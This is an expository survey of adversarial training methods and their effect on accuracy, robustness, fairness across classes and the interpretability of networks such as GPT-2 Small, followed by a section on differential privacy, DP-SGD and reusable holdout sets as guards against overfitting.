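L(x, y; θ) + β max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ).

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities the network outputs, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards stable ones. A larger β gives more weight to stability, and the recommended value for CIFAR-10 is 6.

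In practice, part of the lost accuracy seems to bring no gain in robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports that when a leading method switched to larger perturbations partway through training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 82.09% to 77.57%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 50.72% to 50.91%.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) traced some of this waste to training images that a network classified correctly but that an attack a tenth of the usual size could make it misclassify. Weakening the training perturbations for these images left robustness almost unchanged, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Doing the same for the other images greatly reduced robustness. The researchers suggest that a network can learn little from full-strength perturbations of borderline images, which only complicate the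 boundary between classes.

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one copy of a network on clean images and another on adversarial ones, and periodically merges their weights. Methods like these aim to reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy, whereas the three older methods aim to raise accuracy.

### Virtual adversarial training

An ordinary adversarial attack needs the correct label, because it looks for the change to the input that most increases the loss. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method that instead looks for the change that most alters the network's current prediction, and adds the size of that alteration to the loss as a penalty. Because this doesn't require the correct label, the method can also learn from unlabelled images.

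Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, give a fast way to find this change. The usual first step, following the gradient, fails because the divergence between a prediction and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is zero too. For a small change r, however, the divergence is approximately ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The worst direction is the one in which this curvature is greatest, the dominant eigenvector of H. The algorithm approximates it without computing H:

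1. Choose a random direction d.
2. Move the image a tiny distance along d and compute the gradient of the divergence there.
3. Rescale that gradient to length ε and use it as the perturbation.
4. Update the weights to reduce the ordinary loss plus the divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions.

Repeating the second step did not noticeably improve accuracy, so training takes at most about three times as much computation as usual.

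On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the test error fell from 1.11% to 0.64% with all 60,000 labels. The best result from adversarial training with labels was 0.71%. On CIFAR-10, where the baseline already used dropout, the error fell from 6.67% to 5.81%.

Miyato and colleagues also ran the control that many studies of adversarial training lack, perturbing images in random directions instead of searching for adversarial ones. Random perturbations achieved a little over half of the adversarial method's gain on MNIST and a little under half on CIFAR-10. The search mattered more when labels were scarce. With only 100 labelled digits and the rest unlabelled, the error was 6.81% with random perturbations and 1.36% with adversarial ones. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, the errors were 18.56% and 14.87%. Random perturbations also give a noisier training signal, so in a further test on MNIST the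 team averaged nine of them per update and tuned the penalty's weight, but the random version still did worse.

An artificial example shows how unlabelled data can help. The team gave a small network eight labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones, in two classes. At first the decision boundary cut through groups of points that belonged together. Predictions change quickly near a boundary, so the penalty was high there, and training pushed the boundary into the empty space between the groups.

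### Separate statistics for clean and perturbed images

Batch normalization, a common component of image classifiers, rescales the activations inside a network by their mean and variance over the current batch. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, suspected that adversarial images have different statistics from clean ones, so that figures computed over a mixture suit neither. Their method, AdvProp, keeps two sets of normalization layers and shares all the other layers. Each training step goes as follows:

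1. Take a batch of clean images and search for adversarial perturbations, using the auxiliary normalization layers.
2. Compute the loss on the clean images, using the main normalization layers.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the auxiliary layers.
4. Add the two losses and update the weights.

After training, the auxiliary layers are no longer needed, and the network runs with the main ones.

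Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on ImageNet with EfficientNets, a family of convolutional networks ranging from the small B0 to the large B7. Training B3 on adversarial images alone lowered its clean accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%. AdvProp raised B7's clean accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2%, while networks smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 points. B7 gained more on unusual images, rising from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on Stylized ImageNet. ResNet-50 gained 0.4 points on ImageNet, and 0.8 in a re-implementation reported in *Fast AdvProp* (2022).

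How much separate statistics helped depended on the network. On four ResNets, conventional adversarial training lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8. But EfficientNet-B7 trained on the same mixture of images with shared statistics reached 85.1%, only 0.1 points below AdvProp. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the network's greater capacity and to their smaller ε, 4/255 rather than the 16/255 used in earlier studies. Separate statistics still added 4.3 points to B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A.

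These experiments do not show that the perturbations have to be adversarial. The natural control would be random noise with its own normalization layers. Other alterations may also benefit from separate layers. When the team gave them to images altered by AutoAugment, which rotates and shears them, B0's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 77.9%. The comparison with ordinary training was also unequal in compute, because AdvProp with a five-step search needs about seven forward and backward passes per image instead of one. After training, however, B6 with AdvProp was more accurate than an ordinary B7 and used about half as much compute per prediction.

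### Perturbing the embeddings of a language model

A language model converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. An algorithm can shift an embedding slightly, which is impossible with the word itself. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) used such shifts while fine-tuning language models.

FreeLB starts with a small random shift and moves it several times in the direction that raises the loss, up to a fixed limit. Each move requires a backward pass through the network, and the same pass can supply the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. Standard adversarial training discards these intermediate gradients, but FreeLB averages them and then updates the weights once, so a single search trains the network on several perturbed versions of each sentence. FreeLB also keeps the same dropout units switched off throughout the search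 so that every step attacks the same network.

FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall test score on GLUE, a benchmark of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and the stronger RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. It also raised RoBERTa's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, from 64.44% to 65.36%.

On GLUE's development sets, which researchers use for tuning, the gains from adversarial training were largest for tasks with little training data. RoBERTa's score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement with 8,500 training sentences, rose from 67.57 to 71.12. On a task with 364,000 training examples, it rose only from 92.2 to 92.6. But the CoLA test score rose only from 67.8 to 68.0, so the development figure probably overstates the benefit.

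### Why these methods avoid the usual loss

One reason is that they train less heavily on strong attacks. Virtual adversarial training penalizes almost the same thing as TRADES, but it typically gives the penalty a weight of 1 rather than 6 and searches for one step rather than ten. In the CIFAR-10 experiments with few labels, the best ε was large enough to make images almost unrecognizable. But the one-step search relies on an approximation that holds only for small changes, so at that size it probably finds perturbations much weaker than the worst case.

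*On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, by Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), shows a clear effect of perturbation size (ε) on accuracy. They tested networks on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog. Accuracy on these images was about 74.5% with ordinary training. Adversarial training raised it to 82.7% at an ε of 1/255, but lowered it to 73.8% at the usual 8/255. Accuracy on clean images fell even at 1/255, from 95.1% to 93.3%.

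Adversarial training may help language models so often because words, unlike photographs, do not vary continuously. An image classifier that does not respond to small pixel changes also cannot use faint patterns that would help it classify. But a given word always enters a language model with the same embedding, and the space around that embedding is mostly empty, so smoothing the model's output there should discard little information from real sentences. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

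All three methods also act as regularizers, so they should help most when a network is likely to overfit. The results with few labels fit this, as does AdvProp's larger benefit for larger networks. But regularization does not always require an adversary. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that random noise worked as well as adversarial search for fine-tuning language models. Kireev and colleagues reached 85.0% on damaged images by adding random noise to half of each training batch, compared with 83.4% for their best adversarial training. This comparison somewhat favours noise, because several of the 15 kinds of damage are noise. The best evidence that adversarial search helps is still that virtual adversarial training consistently beat random perturbations.

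### Whether the more accurate models resist attacks

Higher clean accuracy would be more valuable if the models were also secure, but there is little evidence that they are. Miyato and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 network made far fewer errors than an ordinary one on perturbed images, including images perturbed to fool the ordinary network. But they used only their own kind of perturbation, and a determined attacker would search longer than they did.

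Xie and colleagues did not report accuracy under attack. AdvProp trains the auxiliary normalization layers on adversarial images, but the finished network uses the main normalization layers, which processed only clean images during training. The network may well keep little of the resistance to attack it learned.

Zhu and colleagues searched for 2,000 steps per sentence to measure how much the loss could rise within a small distance of the original embeddings. On CoLA, the typical rise was 0.00061 for the ordinary model and 0.00014 for the FreeLB model. Swapping one word for another may move an embedding much further than this test allowed, so the test does not show that the FreeLB model resists real attacks on text.

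The same measurements cast doubt on robustness as the cause of better accuracy. On CoLA, the loss of the model given standard adversarial training could rise by 0.0128, about 20 times as much as the ordinary model's, yet the adversarially trained model scored higher, at 70.84 against 69.91. On MRPC, a test of recognizing paraphrases, FreeLB's model was the most stable but scored 91.17, below the ordinary model's 91.67. These are single models on small datasets, but they show that a more stable model can be less accurate.

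Models that withstand strong attacks show no clear gains in clean accuracy. In Bunzel's collection, the largest lead a robust model had over an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture was 0.4 points.

### Where the losses fall

Adversarial training lowers accuracy far more for some classes than for others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared the errors of an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on clean CIFAR-10 images. The error rose from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars and from 3.5% to 6.4% for ships, but from 10.0% to 26.9% for dogs and from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats. The hard classes also gained the least protection against attacks. The adversarially trained network misclassified 34.3% of attacked car images and 82.7% of attacked cat images.

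CIFAR-10 has equally many images of each class, so rarity cannot be the cause. Xu, Liu and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for two equally common classes with bell-shaped distributions, one more spread out than the other. Suppose each input is a single number, the easy class is centred on −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class is centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 2. The cutoff with the fewest errors is about −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class.

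If an attacker can shift any input by up to 1, the two centres in effect move to −1 and 1. The cutoff has to stay clear of the tightly packed easy class, so it rises to about 0.24. On clean inputs, the error falls to 1.3% for the easy class and rises to 18.9% for the hard class. The average error rises by less than two percentage points.

Losses also depend on the kind of image damage. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) discuss earlier results in which adversarial training helped with noise and many kinds of blur but hurt with fog and low contrast. On the most severe contrast change, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%. They attribute this pattern to adversarial training making networks rely on coarse patterns instead of fine detail. Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail, while fog and contrast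 changes affect coarse patterns.

The explanation is incomplete. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same mixture of coarse and fine patterns as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.29% to 46.26%. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also reports large drops in accuracy on ImageNet, again mainly with fog and contrast. Kireev and colleagues point out that such studies used published robust models without adjusting ε. But even after they tuned ε, accuracy on fog and contrast remained lower than with ordinary training.

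### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can act as a regularizer for clean accuracy and still overfit on attacked images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked a network's test error under attack during training on CIFAR-10. The error was lowest, at 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, about halfway through training. After that, the network kept improving on attacked training images but got worse on attacked test images, and its test error ended at 51.4%. On ImageNet, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Long training rarely causes this kind of overfitting in networks trained without attacks.

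Stopping early avoids most of the damage. TRADES had seemed a substantial advance over standard adversarial training, with an error of 43.4% under the same attack on CIFAR-10, but that figure came from an early checkpoint. Standard adversarial training did just as well when Rice and colleagues stopped it at its best point. Weight penalties and data augmentation did not improve on early stopping. Extra unlabelled data sometimes did, although the results varied widely from one point in training to the next. Gradient noise, which DP-SGD adds for privacy, is another possible remedy.

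Robust overfitting may not be inevitable. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that, if the classes are well separated and the data are good enough, some large networks fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on attacked test data. The proof constructs these networks mathematically, so it does not show that gradient descent would find them.

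## Adversarial training and the interpretability of language models

Adversarially trained image classifiers have internal units that respond to patterns people can recognize. A similar effect in language models would help researchers work out how a model arrives at its output, even for models that nobody attacks. Studies from 2025 and 2026 count features and connections inside networks instead of relying on example pictures, and one of them does so for a language model.

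### Features that share space

Each layer of a language model represents each word as a list of numbers called activations, and many features seem to correspond to directions in the space of these lists. In OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, each list has 768 numbers, so at most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because a readout of one feature also picks up traces of others.

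Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using very small networks that compress a set of features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. With five features and two dimensions, the feature directions can form a regular pentagon. If only one feature is active, with a value of 1, the readout for each neighbouring feature is about 0.31 instead of 0. The network can cancel this error by subtracting a little from every readout and setting negative results to zero. The cancellation fails when both neighbours of a feature are active, because their contributions add up to about 0.62, but this rarely happens if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

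An attacker can cause such coincidences on purpose. Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each, and the attacker can change the value of every input feature by up to 0.05. The readout would move by at most 0.05 without the overlap, but the 100 overlapping features can add another 0.5, so it can move eleven times as far.

In the toy models, vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that if superposition also causes adversarial examples in real networks, robust models should represent fewer features and perform worse, but might be easier to interpret. Both the loss of performance and the gain in interpretability would then result from reduced superposition.

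### Do attacks exploit interference?

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the mechanism on small linear networks that had to say which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. A narrow layer forced the classes to share dimensions. In such a network, the most efficient attack for turning class j into class k is

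δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where E maps the input to the narrow layer and w_k is the direction along which the network reads class k. The attack therefore also changes the evidence for unrelated classes whose directions overlap with this difference. Attacks that the team found by gradient search closely matched the formula, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 would mean the same direction). When the layer was wide enough to give every class a direction at right angles to the rest, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

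The results are less clear-cut for real classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. With two dimensions in that layer, the overlaps predicted most of an attack's effect on unrelated classes, with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the transformers' resistance to attacks stayed low at every width. Interference in that layer therefore can't be the only weakness, and Stevinson and colleagues say only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability.

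Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, they found that adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. Average interference was about twice as high in an ordinary model as in a robust one.

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis estimated them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, only a few of which can be non-zero at a time. Each number has its own direction, and researchers treat these directions as estimates of the network's features. Gorton and Lewis applied autoencoders to the robust ResNet-18 image classifiers that Salman and colleagues had published.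 With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust networks more accurately than those of standard ones. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But activations that vary along fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild, even if the features overlapped just as much.

### Whether robust models represent fewer features

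In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026), Elimadi proposed that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. The experiments used toy models the same size as Gorton and Lewis's, at four sparsity levels from the range where robust models consistently drop more features than ordinary ones. To know in advance which features were non-robust, Elimadi multiplied 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while the ordinary model kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

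This clean result depends heavily on the experiment's design. The attack could move an input by about 1, a tenth of the average input's length, while a weak feature's value never exceeded 0.2, so an attacker could easily erase or fake a weak feature. Ignoring the weak features also added very little to the model's squared error, because a feature 30 times smaller adds 900 times less. In the classification problem of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, ignoring weak features lowered accuracy. Elimadi describes the artificial data as an approximation and leaves tests on real models to later work.

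Real networks don't always lose features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, trained a range of image classifiers adversarially and estimated the effective number of features in each layer as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation in a sparse autoencoder. Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, F is about 1.2.

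Adversarial training increased F on two-class tasks, at most doubling it, and reduced it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers but rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network that becomes robust adds features if it has spare capacity and drops them if it doesn't.

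This could explain why Gorton and Lewis found less superposition in networks of the same design. Their networks had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so they probably had little spare capacity. The two studies also measured different things, and F can rise simply because a network spreads its activation more evenly over the same features. Even so, the increases are evidence against the idea that a network has to give up superposition to become robust. They also suggest that having fewer features isn't the only reason robust networks are easier to interpret.

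### GPT-2 Small with and without adversarial training

A month after the toy-model study, Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Elimadi further trained two copies of the published model on one billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. The standard copy learned to predict the next token as usual. The robust copy saw the same text in the same order, but half of its loss came from perturbed versions of the text. A ten-step search made these by shifting each token's embedding, by up to a tenth of the average embedding's length, in the direction that most increased the loss. After training, perturbing the text this way raised the standard copy's loss by 1.64 and the robust copy's by 0.36.

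The main task was indirect object identification. Given a prompt such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". The standard copy ranked the right name higher in 99.6% of prompts and the robust copy in 99.4%, so any difference inside the models was not due to one of them failing the task.

Elimadi trained sparse autoencoders with 12,288 features on one layer of each copy. At the words that matter for the task, the robust copy had 1,196 active features, 26% fewer than the standard copy's 1,612. The robust copy also needed fewer features to account for 90% of the estimated influence on the answer, 276 against 343. These are similar shares of each copy's active features, so the influence was no more concentrated in the robust copy. The counts were similar when Elimadi retrained the autoencoders from different random starting points.

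Such counts should be checked against other measures. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values can score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Elimadi therefore also measured how quickly the variance of the activations falls from the most important directions to the least. This measure doesn't require an autoencoder, and it also indicated that the robust copy had simpler representations.

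Fewer features do not necessarily mean a simpler computation, so Elimadi also compared circuits, the smallest parts of a network that reproduce a behaviour. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 blocks that process each word separately. Elimadi treated these as the nodes of a graph with 32,491 connections, or edges, and estimated how much each edge affected the answer. Elimadi then kept only the highest-scoring edges and supplied the rest with activations from a prompt in which the names were swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right name that remains after this replacement.

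| Faithfulness reached | Edges needed, standard | Edges needed, robust |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi doesn't count a set of edges as a circuit if its faithfulness is below 85%, because it reproduces the behaviour too poorly. Above that level, the robust copy has a clear advantage, but the ratios probably exaggerate it. With 1,000 edges, faithfulness was 91% in the robust copy and 87% in the standard one. The standard copy's score then rose so slowly that it didn't reach 90% until 4,000 edges. The robust copy's score fell from 97% with 2,000 edges to 92% with 4,000. If the rule required faithfulness to stay above 95% as the circuit grew, the robust copy would need 8,000 edges and the standard copy 16,000, so the advantage would be twofold instead of eightfold.

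The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Elimadi trained six robust copies with attacks of different strengths, and four passed a check that they also resisted strong attacks. Each of the four needed at most 2,000 edges to reach 95%. In another pair of models, trained on a different collection of web text, the standard model needed 8,000 edges and the adversarially trained one needed 2,000. However, each collection had only one standard model for comparison, and Elimadi did not measure how much circuit size varies between standard training runs. The circuit tests also used only 200 prompts.

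It is also unclear whether robustness itself made the circuits smaller, because regularization in general could have had the same effect. A natural control would have been a copy trained on random shifts of the embeddings, as in the experiment by Aghajanyan and colleagues.

### Easier to read or less to read

The robust copy lost some ability. In the Greater-Than task, the model has to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits above 32. The score is the probability it gives to valid endings minus the probability of invalid ones. The standard copy scored 0.671 and the robust copy 0.442, and across attack strengths, models that resisted attacks better generally scored lower. The robust copy used fewer features on this task too, 360 against 563, and needed fewer edges to reach 95% faithfulness. Elimadi does not treat these figures as evidence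 of a simpler mechanism, because a model that does a task less well may have less of a mechanism to find.

This objection is weaker on the name task because both copies almost always chose the right name. Even so, the robust copy might favour the right name by a smaller margin. The faithfulness score would not reflect this, because it measures each copy against its own margin.

A better comparison would match models on overall prediction loss rather than on one task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which tested another way of making models easier to interpret. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss, so worse overall prediction can't explain the difference.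 However, sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and making a model of fixed size sparser reduces its capability.

Gao and colleagues also treat circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability, so they worked out by hand what some of the circuits compute. One circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that the model would fail on long lists, which dilute the average, and it did, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence of understanding than counting edges. Elimadi's study counts edges without working out what they do, and each edge links whole components rather than single neurons, so even a circuit of 1,000 edges leaves a lot to explain.

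The robust GPT-2 Small thus seems to have learned less and to have become somewhat easier to trace on one behaviour it kept. Easier tracing could help someone who plans to use the robust model anyway. It would help less with auditing a standard model, because the two models may perform the same task in different ways.

Models can have readable features without losing ability. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, studied monosemantic features, each of which responds to a single concept. These features made models more robust to noisy inputs, wrong labels and unfamiliar data, and preserving them while fine-tuning large language models reduced overfitting. This robustness differs from resistance to deliberate attacks, but the results suggest that training directly for readable features may work better than hoping they emerge as a side effect.

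It is hard to guess how far the GPT-2 result extends. It comes from one kind of attack on one model, far smaller than current language models, and from a single task on which the two copies performed equally well. Elimadi, an independent researcher, also did both studies alone. If Bereska and colleagues are right about spare capacity, adversarial training could even add features to a large model.

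## Differential privacy as a guarantee against overfitting

Differential privacy's protection against overfitting follows from its definition, whereas experiments have often left it unclear whether robustness causes the useful side effects of adversarial training. An algorithm whose output barely depends on any single training example cannot fit the quirks of its sample, so it performs about as well on new data as on its training data. This guarantee weakens as the privacy weakens, and at the privacy levels common in deep learning it is often too weak to explain how well models generalize.

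### The definition

A training algorithm T takes a dataset S and returns a model. The algorithm has to involve chance, so that the same data can lead to different models. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example, and for any set K of possible models,

Pr[T(S) ∈ K] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(S′) ∈ K] + δ.

Here ε measures the loss of privacy, while in adversarial training ε is the attack limit and δ is the perturbation. At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.11, so changing one person's record can make an outcome at most 11% more likely, apart from the δ term. The factor e^ε rises to about 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5. The δ term is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit, and researchers usually set it below one divided by the number of training examples.

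One simple private algorithm reports an average with added noise. Suppose 10,000 people each have a score between 0 and 1. Changing one person's score can change the average by at most 0.0001. Adding noise from a Laplace distribution, with a typical size of 0.01, then gives ε = 0.01 and δ = 0. The noise hides each person's contribution almost completely, but the reported average is still accurate to about 0.01.

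Two properties make the definition practical. Anyone can process a private output further without weakening the guarantee, as long as they do not go back to the data. When an analyst runs several private analyses on the same data, the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the separate losses, even if they choose each analysis after seeing the earlier results. A thousand analyses at ε = 0.01 therefore have a total ε of at most 10. A sharper theorem lowers this bound to about 1.8 if we allow a δ of one in a million.

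### Training a network with DP-SGD

Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, introduced the version of DP-SGD that most later work builds on. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Form a batch by including each training example with a small fixed probability.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each example in the batch.
3. If an example's gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C. This is the clipping.
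4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the batch size and move the weights a small distance against the result.

DP-SGD clips each example's gradient separately, so no example can move the sum by more than C, and the noise can hide a change of that size. Engineers often clip gradients for reasons other than privacy, but they usually clip the batch average, which one unusual example can still dominate. A separate calculation, the privacy accountant, tracks the total privacy loss. With Abadi and colleagues' accountant, ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so training four times as long about doubles it.

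The noise is large compared with the gradients. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so with σ = 1 the noise vector has a length of about 5,000C, while the clipped gradients of 1,000 examples add up to a vector of length at most 1,000C. Much of the noise cancels over many steps, but *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that DP-SGD often lowers accuracy noticeably, especially at small ε. Results also depend heavily on the clipping limit, learning rate, batch size and activation function.

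### Why privacy limits overfitting

Overfitting can result from learning too much from individual records, as Khatri (2017) points out in *Preventing Overfitting in Deep Learning Using Differential Privacy*, and differential privacy limits how much a model learns from each one. The proof considers replacing a training example z with a fresh example z′ from the same source. Privacy implies that training produces nearly the same distribution of models either way, so the model's behaviour on z is nearly the same whether or not z was in the training set. Because z is a training example in the first case and a new example in the second, the model does about equally well on both kinds on average.

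Suppose a network labels an example z correctly half the time when it hasn't been trained on z, and always when it has. Differential privacy with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 rules out this kind of memorization. Training on z can reduce the chance of an error by a factor of at most 1.11, from 50% to about 45%, so the network can label z correctly at most about 55% of the time.

The argument makes no assumption about the size or design of the network. Classical bounds instead depend on the variety of functions that a model could learn, which is enormous for large neural networks. But the argument concerns only the difference between training and test performance. A useless algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model is perfectly private and never overfits.

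### A holdout set that analysts can reuse

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies this result to testing rather than private training. An analyst can trust a model's accuracy on held-out data (the holdout set) as long as the model does not depend on those data. In machine learning competitions, teams see a score on the same holdout set after every submission and adjust their models accordingly (Hardt, 2015, *The reusable holdout*). Their scores can keep rising even if their models do not improve.

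Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to let the analyst consult the holdout set only through a differentially private algorithm. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, answers questions about averages, such as a classifier's accuracy or the correlation between an attribute and the label:

1. Compute the average on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. Compare the difference between them with a threshold, such as 0.04, after adding noise.
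3. If the difference is below the threshold, return the training average. The analyst learns only that the two averages were close.
4. If it is above the threshold, return the holdout average with added noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

Only answers that expose overfitting use up the budget. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of answers that expose overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size.

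Dwork and colleagues tested the algorithm on generated data that contained nothing to learn. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples with 10,000 random attributes, and the labels were set by coin flips, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation, then combined 500 of them in a simple vote. With ordinary use of the holdout set, the reported accuracy was over 63%.

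A short calculation reproduces this figure. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by luck, and in the holdout set each of them leans towards the label by about 0.015 on average. Together these leanings add up to 7.6, compared with a random spread of 22 in the total, which is enough to get the label right 63% of the time. The analyst used the holdout set both to choose the attributes and to run the final test, so the same luck raised the test score. Cross-validation would not have helped, because it would also have used the same data for both purposes.

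With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within four percentage points of the true 50%. For most attributes, the training and holdout correlations were close enough that the analyst would have received only the training figure, so the choice of attributes depended very little on chance patterns in the holdout set. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes really were slightly correlated with the label, enough for a vote among those 20 to be right about 61% of the time. The analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout did not hide the real pattern.

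The proof does not fully cover these experiments. Its simpler version sets the budget of overfitted answers at τ²n, where n is the size of the holdout set and τ is the tolerated error. With n = 10,000 and the experiment's τ of 0.01, the budget is one answer, and with a τ of 0.05 it would be 25. Dwork and colleagues say they used smaller values than the proof needs, and that these were enough in practice.

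Differential privacy is sufficient but not necessary for this kind of protection. The same paper describes a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which works by revealing very little in total. With 10,000 holdout examples, the chance that the measured accuracy of a classifier chosen in advance is wrong by more than 0.05 is below one in 10²¹. Thirty yes-or-no answers have about a billion possible combinations, each of which could lead the analyst to a different classifier. Even multiplied by a billion, the chance of such an error is below one in a trillion. Dwork and colleagues show that both algorithms work because they limit how much the results reveal about the holdout data.

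### Beyond the average loss

The swapping argument applies to any behaviour of the model that can be expressed as a number. *What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang et al., 2022) builds on this with a concept called distributional generalization. Let φ(z; θ) be a function that takes an example z and a model θ and returns a value between 0 and 1. It could record whether the model is right about z, whether it is right when z belongs to a rare group, or whether it withstands an attack on z. A training algorithm has γ-distributional generalization if, for every such function, the expected value on a training example and the expected value on a new example differ by at most γ.

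Kulynych and colleagues prove that an (ε, δ)-private algorithm satisfies this with

γ = (exp(ε) − 1 + 2δ) / (exp(ε) + 1).

The formula follows from how well someone who sees a trained model can guess whether it came from S or S′. Let a be the chance of a wrong guess when it came from S, and b the chance when it came from S′. Privacy makes the guess hard because it implies that a + e^ε b and e^ε a + b are both at least 1 − δ. Adding the two inequalities shows that a + b is at least 2(1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1). For the best possible guesser, 1 − (a + b) equals the largest difference in the probability of any outcome, which gives γ.

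With δ = 0, the bound is about 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.76 at ε = 2. An older bound, e^ε − 1, exceeds 1 at ε = 1 and so rules nothing out. The new bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because Kulynych and colleagues construct an algorithm that reaches it exactly.

At ε = 2, the bound would still allow a model that is right about every training example and only 24% of new ones. Private networks do much better than this. In experiments on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst-performing group grew with ε. But some experiments went up to ε = 12, where the bound is more than 0.9999, so the privacy guarantee cannot explain a small gap at that level.

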